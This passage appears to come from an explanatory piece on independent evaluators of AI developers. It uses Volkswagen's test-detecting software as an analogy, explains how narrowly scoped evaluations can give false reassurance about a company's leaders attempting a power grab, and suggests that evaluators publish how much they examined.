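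Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and the blood-testing company Theranos as examples of what powerful leaders can do without accountability. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official tests because their software detected the test and cut pollution during it. Researchers in the United States found the higher emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They could do this without Volkswagen's permission, but an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

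Weak checks could do harm if people trust them too much. Suppose outsiders think there is a 1 percent chance that a developer's leaders are attempting a power grab, and narrowly scoped evaluators would detect an attempt one time in five. A clean report should lower the estimate only to about 0.8 percent, but readers who assume the evaluators would catch nine attempts in ten will lower it to 0.1 percent. Employees might also ignore something odd because they think the evaluators would have found it, and lawmakers might see less need for rules that a company cannot negotiate.

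Nobody has measured whether people rely on clean reports in this way, but evaluators can reduce the risk by publishing how much they covered. They could state, for example, that they examined three of the company's eleven models, interviewed 20 of its 3,000 staff, chose five of those 20 themselves and did not receive two documents they requested. If the company would not tell them how many models it had, they could say so.
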